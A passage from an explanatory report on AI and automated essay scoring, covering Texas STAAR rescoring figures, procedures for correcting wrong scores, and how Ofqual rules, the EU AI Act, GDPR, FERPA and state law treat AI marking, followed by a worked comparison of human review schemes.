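Access therefore depends a good deal on the district. Elizalde decided the risk was worth taking, and Dallas sent 5,420 tests in 2025, about a quarter of the total from the state's roughly 1,200 districts and charter systems. Alpine, a district of about 900 students in West Texas, sent 79, and about 37% of those scores went up. A student with the same doubtful essay in a district that sends none has to rely on a parent who knows about the procedure and can afford to lose $50. Ben Jones, the principal of Thomas Jefferson High School in Dallas, thought parents there were unlikely to risk it because most of the students come from low-income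 families.

Dallas sent in 59 of its students' tests for rescoring, and 22 came back with higher scores, including seven that went from failing to passing. With the new scores, one student could stay in an athletics period with the basketball team, another had room for an additional advanced class, and a third moved to a simpler route to graduation. The other schools may be missing similar corrections.

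Requests also miss scores that are too high, and a student can lose extra help as a result. The Texas Education Agency's *Spring 2026 STAAR* describes a new $400 tutoring account for third-graders who fail the reading test. If the engine gives a struggling reader a few points too many, the child may pass, and the family would then not be offered the account.

The same document says parents can read their child's essay online next to one that received full marks, so they can at least look for an error, which is an advantage over seeing only a score. This works best for parents who read English well and have some idea of how markers apply a rubric.

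#### The delay

Schools were due to receive the spring 2026 results for grades 3 to 8 on May 29, and families on June 16. Corrected results were due on July 28, two months after schools' first results. But schools use the first results to decide whether a student needs extra instruction or has met the graduation requirements, according to the Texas Education Agency's *Texas Assessment Program Updates for the 2025–2026 School Year* (2025). Districts can also have little time to request rescoring. For the June 2025 tests, they had one week, from July 29 to August 4 (Texas Education Agency, 2025).

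### Corrections that nobody has to request

Texas has since made part of the process automatic. From December 2025, a person rescores the essay on a reading test whenever the student is one point short of the next performance level. A new law, House Bill 8, does not require this until the 2027–28 school year, but the state started early, according to the Texas Education Agency's *Automatic ECR Rescoring for Students One Point from the Next Performance Level*. Under an amendment proposed in the Texas Legislature, districts would not have to pay for the rescoring.

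This rule is fairer than waiting for requests, since it treats a student in Alpine and one in Dallas alike. It also puts people's time where one point matters most. However, it can miss the largest errors. If an essay received four points too few, the student may be four points below the next level, where the rule does not apply. Students just above a line do not get a second reading either.

Automatic rescoring may also help explain why a smaller share of requests succeeded in 2026. The state may already have rescored many of the borderline tests that districts used to send in.

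A separate review in 2026 went further, because it did not depend on students' scores or on who complained. Each year the state reviews its results, and content experts look at short typed answers that the original scoring rules did not anticipate. Menchaca (2026), in *After rescoring STAAR exams, 11 Texas districts seeing A-F grades improve*, gives the example of a student who types "ferst" when the answer is "first", which the experts may decide to accept. The engine had not scored any of these answers, so the errors cannot be used to judge its accuracy.

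The two routes produced quite different results in the same year.

| | Requests from districts and parents | The state's own review |
|---|---|---|
| What people rescored | Written answers on reading tests | Short typed answers on reading tests |
| Number covered | 64,489 requests | More than 1.6 million exams |
| Students who gained | More than 13,300 | About 27,200 |
| Who had to act first | A district or parent | Nobody outside the agency |
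| Cost to the district | $50 if the score did not rise | None |
| Could scores fall? | No | No |

The review raised only 1.7% of the scores it covered, compared with 21% for requests, but it helped twice as many students. As a result of the review, the state also raised the ratings of nine schools and five districts without an appeal. Central Middle School in Galveston, which had received a D, gained six points.

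Reviewing short answers is much easier than reviewing essays, because once the experts accept "ferst", a computer can find every student who typed it. No two essays are the same, so a state can't correct one and apply the decision to the rest. It can still search for a shared cause, as Massachusetts did after the teacher's report. A complaint is most valuable when someone checks whether it points to a wider fault instead of only correcting that one student's score.

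The state's review did not come out until September 4, three weeks after the school ratings and more than three months after schools received the first student results. By then, some of the 27,200 students had probably started the year in classes chosen using their old scores.

### Correcting a student's record

Correcting a score involves more than changing the number, because people may already have acted on it. In Minnesota in 2000, some students had missed out on diplomas or attended summer school unnecessarily because of wrong scores before anyone found the error. A school or exam body should put one person in charge of the whole procedure and postpone decisions that depend on the doubtful scores until the investigation ends.

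#### Find everyone affected

The first wrong score found can help investigators find others. They should check what that essay has in common with other essays, such as the question, date, batch or software version. They can do this only if the system recorded those details when it gave the mark.

Suppose a school district with 10,000 essays finds a zero that should have been a six, and sees in the log that the engine scored it on the afternoon of May 3. People re-mark everything from that afternoon and find that all the other wrong scores were given within the same twenty minutes. The district then has them re-mark the essays from the hours on either side, plus a random 300 from the rest of the testing period. If the 300 contain no similar error, the rate outside the affected period is probably below 1%. That could still mean up to 100 wrong scores, so a district that cannot explain the fault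 should check more essays.

The search should include scores that are too high. Texas does not lower scores on review, and there is a case for this, because students may already have made plans based on the result. But the school can let a student keep a pass and still offer the help a correct score would have brought. It is best to settle the policy before an error occurs, when nobody knows which students will benefit.

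Sometimes nobody can tell which students a problem affected. In Massachusetts, an essay question might have disturbed some students and hurt their performance on later questions. A study found that it had probably influenced relatively few students, but could not rule out a greater effect on some of them. Massachusetts DESE therefore granted exceptions to the required graduation score for all students whose earlier results were on track to meet it. This was a flawed question, not a scoring error, but the same remedy would suit a scoring engine fault with no usable log.

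#### Fix every copy

A wrong score can quickly spread to the gradebook, the transcript, the state's database, the parents' online account and next year's class lists, and it may be included in a grade average or a school rating. If it was in the data used to train or test the engine, it needs correcting there too, or the engine may learn to repeat it.

A corrected score does not always reach every official record. In Texas, corrections made after a set deadline go into later updates but not into the final reports used for school ratings, according to the Texas Education Agency's *Reporting Events*. A school's rating can therefore still count a fail after the student's own record has been corrected to a pass.

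In June 2025, the Arlington school district sent in 4,370 tests for rescoring. In late July, the state told the district that a problem at the state's end would keep the new scores out of that summer's ratings. The Fort Worth Star-Telegram's *AI scoring errors on STAAR exams lead Arlington ISD to appeal* (2025) reports that, according to the district, five schools received lower ratings than they should have. The new scores may have missed the ratings because the contractor's system listed the files as processed when they had never reached the rescoring queue, according to Citizen Portal's *Arlington ISD* (2025), a computer-generated summary of a school board meeting.

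The district had to appeal. According to a Texas Education Agency notice (2025), the state was due to release final ratings on December 11, almost four months after the first ones. Until then, a family choosing a school in Arlington would have seen the old ratings. The school report cards, which also show the ratings, were not due to be updated until mid-January.

Someone should therefore open each place where the score appears and read it, because a message that the system has accepted a correction doesn't confirm that the score changed everywhere. If hundreds of students are affected, checking twenty records in every system will at least show whether the update reached that system.

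The old score should stay on file with the date and reason for the change, stored where later users of the grade will not mistake it for the current one. Texas does some of this for automatic rescoring. A report described in the Texas Education Agency's *Additional STAAR Reports* gives districts each student's original and new essay scores. Districts can compare the two to see which students need a new decision and to look for patterns in the errors.

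#### Reopen the decisions

For each affected student, someone has to list the decisions that used the old score, such as placement in a remedial class, and check whether the correct score would have changed any of them, because correcting the record does not reverse those decisions. That person should start with the list of uses of the scores drawn up before the school introduced the software.

At Thomas Jefferson High School, this meant changing timetables for the new school year, which was still possible in July but would have been harder in October. A student who has spent two months in the easier class might struggle after a sudden move, so the school should offer the move along with help catching up, and let the student and family decide. If the scholarship money has gone to someone else or the university place is full, the school can write to the institution, explain that the error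 was not the student's, and ask what it can still offer.

This takes staff time that budgets for grading software rarely include. In 2000, Minneapolis needed about 45 minutes for each affected student. At that rate, a district with 200 affected students needs 150 hours, most of it from counsellors during their busiest weeks.

#### Tell the student

The school should tell the student the old score, the new score, what caused the error and which decisions it is reopening. Teachers need the same information, particularly any who have seen the old score on a class list. A corrected number in an online account is easy to overlook, and a student who has spent the summer believing they failed may not think to check.

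Correcting a wrong score quickly matters because it may lower a student's confidence before it affects their work. If the old score was a fail, talking to the student is better than sending a form letter. When staff at Thomas Jefferson told students that their scores had gone up, one answered, "I knew I should have passed. I worked so hard."

Students whose scores stay the same after a rescore should also get a reply. They should be told that a person has now marked the essay and why it earned that score, so that they do not dismiss a correct low mark.

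## What law and regulators require

Depending on the country and the kind of grade, the law may require a school to correct a wrong score or explain one it leaves unchanged. The laws described here mostly concern who made the decision, what the student can find out about it, and whether someone has to look at the work again. None of them sets a maximum error rate for grading software.

To compare them, suppose a teacher asks a language model to mark an essay, and it suggests a failing grade. The teacher approves the grade without rereading the essay, and the student fails the course.

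### Ofqual's rule on AI as the sole marker

In September 2023, Ofqual told England's exam boards and other awarding organisations that using AI as the sole marker of students' work breaks its regulations. The rule covers GCSEs, A levels and regulated vocational qualifications, which together account for about 11 million certificates a year. It does not cover homework or university degrees.

Ofqual's regulations require human judgement in marking decisions, and Ofqual thought bias, inaccuracy and a lack of transparency could make AI marking unfair (Ofqual, 2024). Ofqual's *Using AI in marking* (2026) adds a concern about appeals. Students can challenge an exam mark and get a review, but if software gave the mark, there may be no reliable explanation for it.

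Ofqual would have to change its requirement for human judgement before an exam board could let AI mark alone, even if better software resolved the concern about accuracy.

It has not done so. Ofqual replaced its 2024 policy paper on 16 July 2026, and its summary of the new version puts more weight on efficiency, innovation and growth. But Ofqual says "our regulatory approach remains the same" in a notice reproduced in *Update to Ofqual’s approach to regulating the use of artificial intelligence*, a news item from BATOD, an association of teachers of deaf children. That month the chief regulator, Ian Bauckham, also acknowledged that AI could make marking cheaper and more accurate, FE Week reported.

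Some in the industry want Ofqual to move faster. The e-Assessment Association's *The eAA responds to Ofqual's AI update* cites a project in which AI agreed with benchmark marks more than 91% of the time and sent answers it had marked with low confidence to people. That figure is hard to judge without knowing the mark scale or what counted as agreement.

The word "sole" is somewhat open to interpretation. Williamson describes the rule as excluding AI as the "sole or primary marker". An English exam board could not copy the Texas system, because software is the only marker for most answers there. Ofqual allows computers to apply a marking scheme that experts have fixed in advance, as with the answer "oxygen", and does not count this as AI. A feature-based essay engine is harder to classify, because its weights come from training and not directly from experts.

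Gateway Qualifications, an awarding body, also applies the rule to assessments that schools and colleges mark themselves. Its notice, *AI not permitted as the sole marker of learners’ work*, quotes Ofqual's definition of an assessor as a person who uses criteria to judge what level a learner has reached.

If the failed essay is part of a regulated qualification, the teacher has probably broken Ofqual's rule, because a person approved the mark but nobody judged the essay against the criteria. The rule would not apply to an ordinary school essay.

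### Academic judgment at universities

British universities set their own marking rules, and students have little power to challenge their marks. Students in England and Wales can take complaints to an ombudsman, the Office of the Independent Adjudicator, but the Higher Education Act 2004 bars it from considering a complaint "to the extent that it relates to matters of academic judgment". For example, a student can complain that the university lost two pages of an essay, but not that the essay deserved a 45 instead of a 38.

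The OIA's *Rule 4 and Rule 5* defines academic judgment as a judgment on a matter "where the opinion of an academic expert is essential", and notes that not every judgment by an academic qualifies. Wonkhe's *AI marking could cost universities their get out of jail free card* (2026), by Jim Dickinson, argues that universities could lose this protection by using AI to mark:

1. The law protects an expert's opinion of the work.
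2. Whether an expert ever formed an opinion is a question of fact, and the OIA can examine facts and procedures.
3. If a lecturer only approved a model's mark, there may be no expert opinion to protect.

The definition in the University of Cambridge's *Academic Judgment* refers to the knowledge and expertise that staff and external examiners draw on when they reach a decision. This fits the argument, since a lecturer who hasn't read the essay has drawn on very little of either.

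A university could answer that a lecturer who approves a mark adopts it. Guidelines for assessors published by Times Higher Education roughly agree, stating that AI tools do not reduce the assessor's accountability and that students still cannot challenge academic judgment. But accepting responsibility for a mark is different from judging the work. The university has a better answer if the lecturer read the essay, formed a view and used the model's mark only as a check.

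The ombudsman, the OIA, has so far described one relevant case, in *AI and academic misconduct* (2025), and it does not settle the matter. An MBA student complained that AI had written part of their dissertation feedback, which the university denied. The OIA rejected the complaint, giving more weight to the marker's account of how they had marked the dissertation than to an AI detection tool. It also noted that two people had marked the work and that an external examiner had confirmed the quality of the assessment.

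In the example, the lecturer would have to admit that they had not reread the essay. The student could then complain about how the university reached the mark, and would not have to argue that it was too low. The OIA could not decide that the essay deserved a pass, but it could recommend that the university mark it again. The complaint would be stronger if the university's rules required a person to mark every essay. If the rules allowed lecturers to approve a model's marks without reading the essays, the student would have to argue that the procedure was unfair.

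Universities can reduce this risk, as well as anchoring, by having lecturers record a mark and a short reason before they see the model's.

### The EU AI Act

The European Union adopted its AI Act in 2024. Its strictest rules for permitted uses apply to a list of "high-risk" ones, including four in education:

- deciding who gets into a school or course, or assigning students to one
- evaluating learning outcomes, including when the results guide what a student learns next
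- assessing what level of education someone should receive or can enter
- detecting prohibited behaviour during tests

Essay grading falls under the second, and placement in an easier or harder class probably falls under the third. The EU amended the Act in July 2026, but Reed Smith's *EU AI Act next level applies as of 2 August 2026* notes that the substance of the list did not change.

#### The exemption for narrow and checking tasks

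A tool on the list is not high-risk if it poses no significant risk of harm, for example because it does not materially influence the decision. To qualify for this exception, it must also perform a narrow procedural task, improve the result of finished human work, detect departures from earlier decision patterns, or prepare for a human assessment. A tool that detects departures must not replace or influence the earlier human assessment without proper human review.

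The Act's preamble gives the example of software that checks, after a teacher has finished grading, whether some grades depart from that teacher's usual pattern. The classifications in the table are interpretations of the text, not official rulings.

| Tool | Probably high-risk? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Suggests a mark that the teacher can accept or change | Yes | It influences the grade |
| Flags grades that depart from the teacher's own pattern | No | It matches the preamble's example |
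| Marks essays separately and flags large differences from the teacher's marks | Unclear | It checks finished work, but also evaluates the essay itself |
| Improves the wording of a teacher's finished comments | No | The teacher has already judged the work |
| Highlights relevant passages before the teacher marks | Unclear | This is preparation, but it could steer the teacher towards a mark |

The exemption never covers a listed tool that profiles people, meaning it uses personal data to evaluate things about them, such as their performance. Software that tracks a student's weaknesses over a year probably does this. It is less clear whether marking a single essay counts as profiling.

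A company that relies on the exemption has to document its reasons before it sells the tool. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the official text of the July amendments, still requires the company to register the tool in an EU database, though with less information than before. National authorities can ask to see this assessment, and a school can ask the company for it too.

Under the Act, a tool's classification depends on what its provider intends it for, and the provider of a general chatbot may not intend it for grading. An organisation that uses a general system for a high-risk purpose can itself become the provider and take on the provider's much heavier duties. This could happen to a school that adopts an ordinary chatbot as its official essay marker.

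#### Oversight, information and explanation

The provider of a high-risk grading tool must design it so that people can oversee it effectively. They need to be able to understand its limits, override its output and stay aware of the tendency to rely on it too much. The school using the tool, which the Act calls the deployer, has duties of its own:

- follow the provider's instructions
- give the job of oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support
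- monitor how the tool works and report serious problems
- keep the automatic logs it controls for at least six months
- tell students that it uses the tool to make or help make decisions about them

Public bodies, and private ones that provide public services, must also assess the effects on people's fundamental rights before first using the tool.

Six months is a short time to keep grading logs. If a student fails in June and a university asks about the grade the following February, the logs may be gone, so a school should keep them at least as long as a student can appeal.

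Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation when a decision based on a high-risk system's output has legal or similarly significant effects on them and they believe it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. Even if a person made the final decision, the school must explain the AI's role in it and its main elements. Article 86 does not entitle the student to a new mark.

#### When the duties start

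The July amendments postponed most of this. The EU had planned to start the high-risk duties on 2 August 2026, but technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The official text now sets these dates for education:

| Situation | When the high-risk duties apply |
|---|---|
| Tool first sold or used from 2 December 2027 | From the start |
| Tool already on the market before then | Only after a significant change to its design |
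| Older tool intended for use by public authorities | By 2 August 2030, even without a change |

The second row could exempt a lot of software. If a company sells one copy of a grading tool in November 2027, it can keep selling that tool to private schools without meeting the new duties, as long as the design stays the same. Replacing the language model inside the tool might count as a significant change, but the text does not settle this. State schools may fall under the third row, depending on whether they count as public authorities.

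The amendments do not mention the right to explanation in Article 86, so formally it has applied since 2 August 2026. But it covers only high-risk systems, and the rules that classify a system as high-risk do not apply to education until December 2027. A student who asked for an explanation before then would probably have to rely on data protection law.

Two other changes already affect schools. The Act used to require organisations to ensure that staff had enough "AI literacy", but now requires only that they take measures to support its development. The amendments also let schools and other users of AI process sensitive data, such as students' ethnicity, to detect and correct bias, but only where strictly necessary and with safeguards such as limits on who sees the data. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) points out that this permission does not oblige anyone to look for bias, but it removes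 one legal obstacle to comparing an engine's marks across groups of students.

Under these rules, the tool in the example is high-risk because it suggests the grade. No article expressly requires the teacher to reread each essay. But if the new duties apply to the tool, a school whose teachers routinely approve failing grades without reading the essays would struggle to show that it had arranged effective oversight. The school would also have to tell the student that it uses the tool and, if the student asked about the failed course, explain the tool's part in the grade.

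### Data protection law

#### Decisions based solely on software

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) already applies to grading. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right does not apply when the decision is necessary for a contract, when EU or national law authorises it, or when the person explicitly consents. A state school would usually need a law authorising fully automated grading, because a pupil who depends on the school for a grade is hardly free to refuse consent.

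One homework mark is unlikely to have a significant enough effect, but failing a course may if it stops a student from graduating or entering a university. Guidelines from the EU's data protection authorities list decisions on access to education, such as university admission, as examples of decisions that can have such effects.

Under the same guidelines, a teacher's approval makes the decision a human one only if the teacher's involvement is meaningful and the teacher has the authority and competence to change the result. An organisation cannot avoid Article 22 by having someone routinely apply the software's output. In 2023 an Amsterdam appeal court took a similar view in a case about drivers Uber had removed from its app, because Uber had not shown that its staff played more than a symbolic part in the decisions.

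In the example, the teacher had the authority to change the grade but did not check whether it was right. A court could well treat the grade as a solely automated decision. If the teacher had reread the essay and agreed that it should fail, Article 22 would not apply, even if the grade was wrong.

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewording Article 22 in a separate bill, so schools should check the current text before relying on these details.

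#### The SCHUFA ruling

SCHUFA is a German company that calculates how likely people are to repay debts. A woman who had been refused a loan asked how it had calculated her score. It explained the general method but not how it weighted the information. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied scores and that the banks made the decisions.

In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice held that calculating a credit score is itself an automated decision if the organisation that receives the score "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter a contract. According to the German court that referred the case, a poor score led banks to refuse a loan almost every time. If only the bank's decision counted, Article 22 of the GDPR would not cover the company that calculated the score, and the bank might not be able to explain the score.

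An engine might score an essay that nobody reads, and a university might then admit students almost entirely by exam rank. By analogy with the SCHUFA ruling on credit, the exam body's score could be the automated decision, even though an admissions officer signs the rejection letter. The argument is weaker if the university also considers interviews or other grades, and a court would still have to decide how far the ruling applies to education.

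In a later credit-scoring case, decided in 2025, the court held that people are entitled to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually used to reach the result, and that a complicated formula is not enough. If courts apply this to grading, a school could not meet its duty by naming the language model and sending the student the prompt.

#### Exam scripts and the Nowak ruling

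Article 16 of the GDPR lets people have inaccurate data about them corrected. The Court of Justice set limits on how the right to correction applies to exams in 2017, in a case brought by Peter Nowak, a trainee accountant in Ireland who had failed an exam and wanted to see his script. The court held that a candidate's written answers and the examiner's comments on them are the candidate's personal data, so the candidate can generally ask to see them.

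But Nowak could not use the right to correction to change wrong answers, because a wrong answer accurately records what the candidate knew at the time. The court said a candidate could use the right if, for example, an exam body mixed up two scripts, lost part of one, or kept comments that did not accurately record the examiner's evaluation.

Data protection law's accuracy requirement covers many of the faults that grading systems can introduce. A record is inaccurate if, for example, handwriting software misreads an answer or a database saves a zero in place of a six. But the law offers little help when an examiner gives a seven to an essay that deserves an eight, because the record accurately reflects the examiner's opinion.

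The example falls between these. The gradebook accurately shows the grade the teacher approved. But if it presents the model's comments as the teacher's evaluation, the student could argue that it is inaccurate, because the teacher made no evaluation. Nowak does not settle this, and even if the student won, the school might only have to state where the comments came from.

Norway's data protection authority went further in 2020. The International Baccalaureate had cancelled its exams and calculated grades partly from schools' past results, much as England did. The authority announced that it intended to order the organisation to correct the grades because they did not accurately reflect students' own achievement. This was not a final order, but it suggests that an authority may treat a grade as inaccurate if it depends on other people's work.

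#### The UK's 2025 changes

The UK kept the GDPR after leaving the EU, but the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 loosened its limits on automated decisions from February 2026. Organisations can now make significant decisions by software alone in more circumstances, provided they tell the person about the decision and let them comment on it, contest it and obtain human intervention. Stricter limits remain for decisions based on sensitive data, such as health or religion. A grade for an essay about the student's own illness might fall under those limits.

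The Act defines a solely automated decision as one with "no meaningful human involvement". A fail that a teacher approves without rereading the essay probably meets that definition. Under EU law, the school could make such a decision only if one of the exceptions applied. Under UK law, the school could make it but would have to let the student contest it, and whoever reviewed the case would have to do more than approve the mark again. Ofqual's rule still forbids such decisions for regulated qualifications.

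UK law also limits the practical effect of Nowak. Candidates cannot use data protection law to obtain their own exam answers, though they can usually obtain the examiner's comments and marks.

### The United States

#### What FERPA lets families correct

The Family Educational Rights and Privacy Act (FERPA), a federal law from 1974, covers schools and colleges that receive federal education funding. Parents can see their child's education records and ask the school to amend anything inaccurate or misleading. The rights pass to the student at 18 or on entering college. If the school refuses to amend a record, it must offer a hearing before someone with no direct interest in the outcome. If the family loses, it can add a statement to the record, and the school must include the statement whenever it discloses the disputed part.

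FERPA generally does not cover disputes about whether a student deserved a better grade. Its sponsors explained in 1974 that families could use a FERPA hearing to correct a grade the school had recorded wrongly, but not to argue that the teacher should have given a higher one. Otherwise every disappointing grade could lead to a formal hearing. Courts have followed this distinction.

If the teacher in the example approved a 58 and the gradebook shows 58, the school recorded the grade correctly. FERPA therefore probably does not help the family, even though nobody reread the essay. If the teacher had changed the 58 to a 68 but the software had saved the old number, the family could demand a correction. The Massachusetts scores might also have qualified for correction if the fault occurred when the system saved them.

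The family can probably still use FERPA to ask to see the model's suggested mark and comments, if the school or its vendor keeps them in the student's file. If the suggested mark matches the final grade, the family has a reason to ask whether the teacher read the essay, though a match does not prove that the teacher didn't. Families cannot sue under FERPA, because the Supreme Court ruled in 2002 that only the federal government can enforce it.

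#### State law and professional judgment

State laws on changing grades may matter more. In California's public schools, the grade is the one "determined by the teacher", and it is final unless there was a clerical or mechanical mistake, fraud, bad faith or incompetency. A family could argue that a teacher who approved a model's grade without reading the work did not determine it, and the school could reply that approving the grade counts as determining it. In Texas, a teacher's grade is final unless the school board finds it arbitrary, erroneous or inconsistent with the district's grading policy. A district can therefore write a policy requiring teachers to read the work, which would give families a clear ground for asking the board to change a failing grade on work the teacher did not read.

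Students at public institutions in the US can also challenge grades under the Constitution, but on narrower grounds. In *Regents of the University of Michigan v. Ewing* (1985), the Supreme Court said judges should not override an academic decision unless it departs so far from accepted norms that those responsible "did not actually exercise professional judgment". This resembles the British argument about academic judgment, and a grade that an instructor approves without reading the work seems open to the same objection. But a student would first have to show that the grade deprived them of something the Constitution protects, which is difficult to show for one failed course.

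#### State rules on automated scoring

Under federal law, the annual tests that states use to hold schools accountable must be valid, reliable and consistent with professional testing standards. The law does not specify how many answers people must score. The 10% check in Massachusetts and the 25% human share in Texas appear in the state agencies' own scoring procedures. Colorado passed a broader AI law in 2024 that covered decisions about access to education. Legislators postponed it the next year, so schools there need to check which version now applies.

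Texas's House Bill 8 will make the state's automatic rescoring of borderline reading-test essays a legal requirement. It does not cover classroom work, so a student who fails an essay by one point because a teacher approved a model's mark will have to persuade the school or its board that the grade was wrong.

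## Choosing how much review each use needs

England does not allow AI to be the sole marker for regulated qualifications, but otherwise the law mostly leaves schools and exam bodies to decide how many essays a person should read. People who have studied the question give different answers, partly because they are considering different kinds of marking.

### Three positions on human marking

#### A person decides every mark

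The Cambridge-led team that tested language models on psychology essays wants a person to always set the final mark, with AI as what the University of Cambridge calls a "second pair of eyes". The AI marks each essay separately, and if the two marks differ widely, the essay goes to another person. OpRaise would also let AI pick out the essays that are hardest to mark or expand a marker's brief comments, so AI would do slightly more than flag discrepancies.

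The main argument for this arrangement is that it avoids anchoring. OpRaise also warns that a university that cuts its marking staff may struggle to return to human marking if a new version of the model is worse. It would also have fewer human marks to test the new version against.

First marking takes as long as before, and the flagged essays add more work. If a university flagged every essay that the person and the software put in different degree classes, then on OpRaise's figures another reader would be needed for 37% of the essays at Cambridge, 47% at Nottingham and 65% at Manchester Metropolitan. Flagging only large gaps between the two marks would reduce the extra reading but would miss small gaps that decide the degree class.

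#### An assessor reads everything, with help from AI

City & Guilds' *Using AI with confidence* allows AI to help with marks and comments if an assessor reads every submission in full. NCFE's *Using AI with confidence*, from another British awarding body, has nearly the same wording, so the two guides count as one opinion. Both cover work that colleges and training centres mark themselves. A centre with only one assessor can follow this approach, and the assessor still gets to know each learner's work. The guides also require regular audits and a procedure for when the assessor and the AI disagree.

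Both guides acknowledge that reading everything reduces the time saved. A British trial supported by Jisc, which advises colleges and universities on technology, suggests there may be no long-term saving, according to Times Higher Education's *Retaining human oversight of AI marking 'complex', trial finds* (2026). Neither guide requires the assessor to choose a mark before seeing the AI's, so the AI's mark could anchor the assessor's.

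The London School of Economics is stricter. *LSE Principles and Guidance for AI-assisted Marking & Feedback* (Gordon and Walker, 2025) sets rules for a pilot year in which staff normally do the main reading, and AI may not determine a mark or replace a second marker. Multiple-choice tests are exempt. In one example, a lecturer with more than 100 essays to mark in two weeks notes how well each essay meets each criterion, and a language model turns the anonymous notes into draft comments. The lecturer saves time on writing but not on reading, and never sees a suggested mark.

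#### Software marks most of the work

In Massachusetts and Texas, software marks most of the written answers on many state tests, and people mark a share. The main reasons are speed and money. A state can also afford to test its software far more than a school can. Williamson points out that such testing is most worthwhile when the software marks the same skill in the same kind of student year after year.

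Williamson also describes several costs:

- The testing body has to show that the marks are valid and fair, and experts do not agree on how much evidence is enough.
- If a check turns up a wrong mark that nobody can explain, the body may have to re-mark everything.
- Teachers who mark exams take what they learn back to their classrooms. With fewer of them marking, schools lose some of that expertise, and fewer people can recognise the engine's mistakes.
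- An engine trained on old marks keeps applying the standards of the year they came from, even if teachers' ideas of good work have changed.

These positions conflict less than they seem to. The Cambridge-led team tested general models on 87 different assignments, whereas a state can train an engine on thousands of answers to one question. Poor results on university essays are therefore weak evidence about a state's engine, and good results on a state test don't justify letting a chatbot grade a dissertation.

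### The dispute over double standards

Supporters of automated marking can reply that human markers are hard to inspect too. Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2019) make this argument about automated decisions in general in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*. People rely on hunches and first impressions, are often mistaken about their own motives, and may invent their reasons afterwards. Yet we usually accept a few sentences of explanation from an official. Zerilli and colleagues think it is unfair to demand that software reveal its inner workings, especially if the demand leads an organisation to choose a simpler system that makes worse decisions.

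The argument fits marking quite well. An examiner who writes "thin argument, 11 out of 20" has not explained why the essay did not get 12. People may also think human marking is more accurate than it is. No More Marking's *The ethics of AI assessment*, a post on an assessment company's blog, describes students and teachers who were "genuinely shocked" to hear that a student has only a 52% chance of getting their true grade in GCSE English Literature. That figure counts other defensible grades as wrong, but their surprise suggests they had been comparing AI with an examiner more accurate than real ones.

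In *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, Hill breaks the double standard argument into two premises. The first is that opaque AI is at least as transparent as human decision-makers. The second is that, if so, it is a mistake to want AI to be more transparent.

The philosopher Jocelyn Maclure, whose reply Williamson applies to marking, rejects the first premise because it covers only individual minds. A judge may be biased, but courts have procedures designed to limit the effect of that bias. Similarly, exam boards train their examiners, monitor their marks and let students ask for a review.

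Adams (2023) argues in *Defending explicability as a principle for the ethics of artificial intelligence* that other people can often explain a doctor's decision from the norms of the profession, even when the doctor cannot. Adams draws on Peters, who argues in *Explainable AI lacks regulative reasons* that an expert's quick judgement can still be based on reasons absorbed in training. Similarly, a senior examiner might work out why a colleague gave an essay a mark of 11, because both learned to apply the same mark scheme, but it is much harder to work out why a language model gave that mark.

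The second premise is also doubtful. If both kinds of marking are opaque, a school could reasonably ask for better explanations of both. In *Algorithmic and human decision making*, Günther and Kasirzadeh even defend a higher standard of transparency for algorithms in some situations.

Maclure's reply is convincing for exam boards but much less so for a teacher who marks alone and unmonitored. Software that the school audits regularly could be better supervised than that teacher, so it makes sense to compare the whole process, including the checks, with what the school does now. *The ethics of deploying large language models in high stakes automarking* (2025) compares automated marking with well-functioning human exam marking. That comparison is right for an exam board, but many classrooms would not meet that standard either.

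A school can also require the same accuracy from software and people but audit the software more often, because one program can repeat the same error in every essay it marks.

### Comparing review schemes

Suppose an engine has marked 10,000 essays, and 500 of the marks are wrong enough to change an outcome such as a pass or fail. A person marking blind catches 80% of these errors in the essays they review, and a third reader settles every disagreement correctly. These invented numbers illustrate how much it matters which essays are chosen for review.

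| Scheme | Essays people read again | Errors corrected | Errors left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Appeals only | At least 50 | 50 | 450 |
| Blind second marking of a random 2,500 | 2,500 | 100 | 400 |
| Blind second marking of the 2,500 nearest the cut score | 2,500 | 320 | 180 |
| Blind second marking of all 10,000 | 10,000 | 400 | 100 |

The first row assumes that a tenth of the affected students, or 50, appeal and that all of them succeed. In the second row, a random quarter of the essays contains about a quarter of the errors, or 125, and the markers catch 100 of them. The third row assumes that the essays nearest the cut score contain 400 of the 500 errors, because a small mistake there is enough to change the outcome.

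Extending review from the 2,500 essays nearest the cut score to all 10,000 means reading another 7,500 essays to correct 80 more errors. At ten minutes an essay, each of those corrections takes nearly 16 hours of reading, compared with 1.3 hours near the cut score. That much reading may be justified if it saves a student's diploma, but it is hardly justified to correct a homework mark.

The 80% also depends on reviewers marking without seeing the engine's mark. If reviewers who could see it caught only half of the errors, checking all 10,000 essays would leave 250 errors. Marking only the nearest 2,500 blind would leave 180, with a quarter of the reading. The figure of half is a guess, because the Greek experiment measured how far teachers moved a mark, not how many outcomes they corrected. Still, an awarding body that requires assessors to read every essay should also require them to decide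 on a mark before they see the engine's.

The figure for appeals is probably optimistic, because few students complain about a mark that is too high. Times Higher Education's *AI tends to mark students’ essays higher than humans* (2026) reports a study of 50 undergraduate bioscience essays in which ChatGPT gave higher marks on average than people did. If 400 of the 500 errors favoured the student, only 100 students would have a reason to appeal. Ten of them would appeal, leaving 490 errors uncorrected.

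#### Why a random sample is still needed

Checking the essays nearest the cut score corrects the most errors for the time spent, but it gives a misleading estimate of the engine's overall error rate. The markers would find 320 errors in 2,500 essays, or 12.8%. If the exam body applied that rate to all 10,000 essays, it would estimate 1,280 errors. If it counted successful appeals instead, it would conclude there were only 50.

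A random sample of 2,500 would give a much better estimate. The markers would find about 100 errors, or 4%. Since they catch only 80% of the errors they see, the true rate is about 5%, or 500 errors in all. The exam body can estimate what share of errors its markers catch by planting known ones.

It can also combine the two methods by marking the nearest 2,500 essays and a random 500 of the rest, which adds about 83 hours. The other 7,500 essays contain 100 errors, so the 500 should include six or seven, and the markers should find about five. Finding five would suggest about 94 errors far from the cut score. With so few found, the true number could plausibly be from 30 to 220, but even this rough estimate is useful if the engine changes.

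For example, an update might cause the engine to mis-score an unusual style of essay, so that errors far from the cut score rise from 100 to 400. The people marking essays near the cut score might notice nothing, but those marking the random 500 would find about 21 errors instead of 5.

### Matching the review to the use

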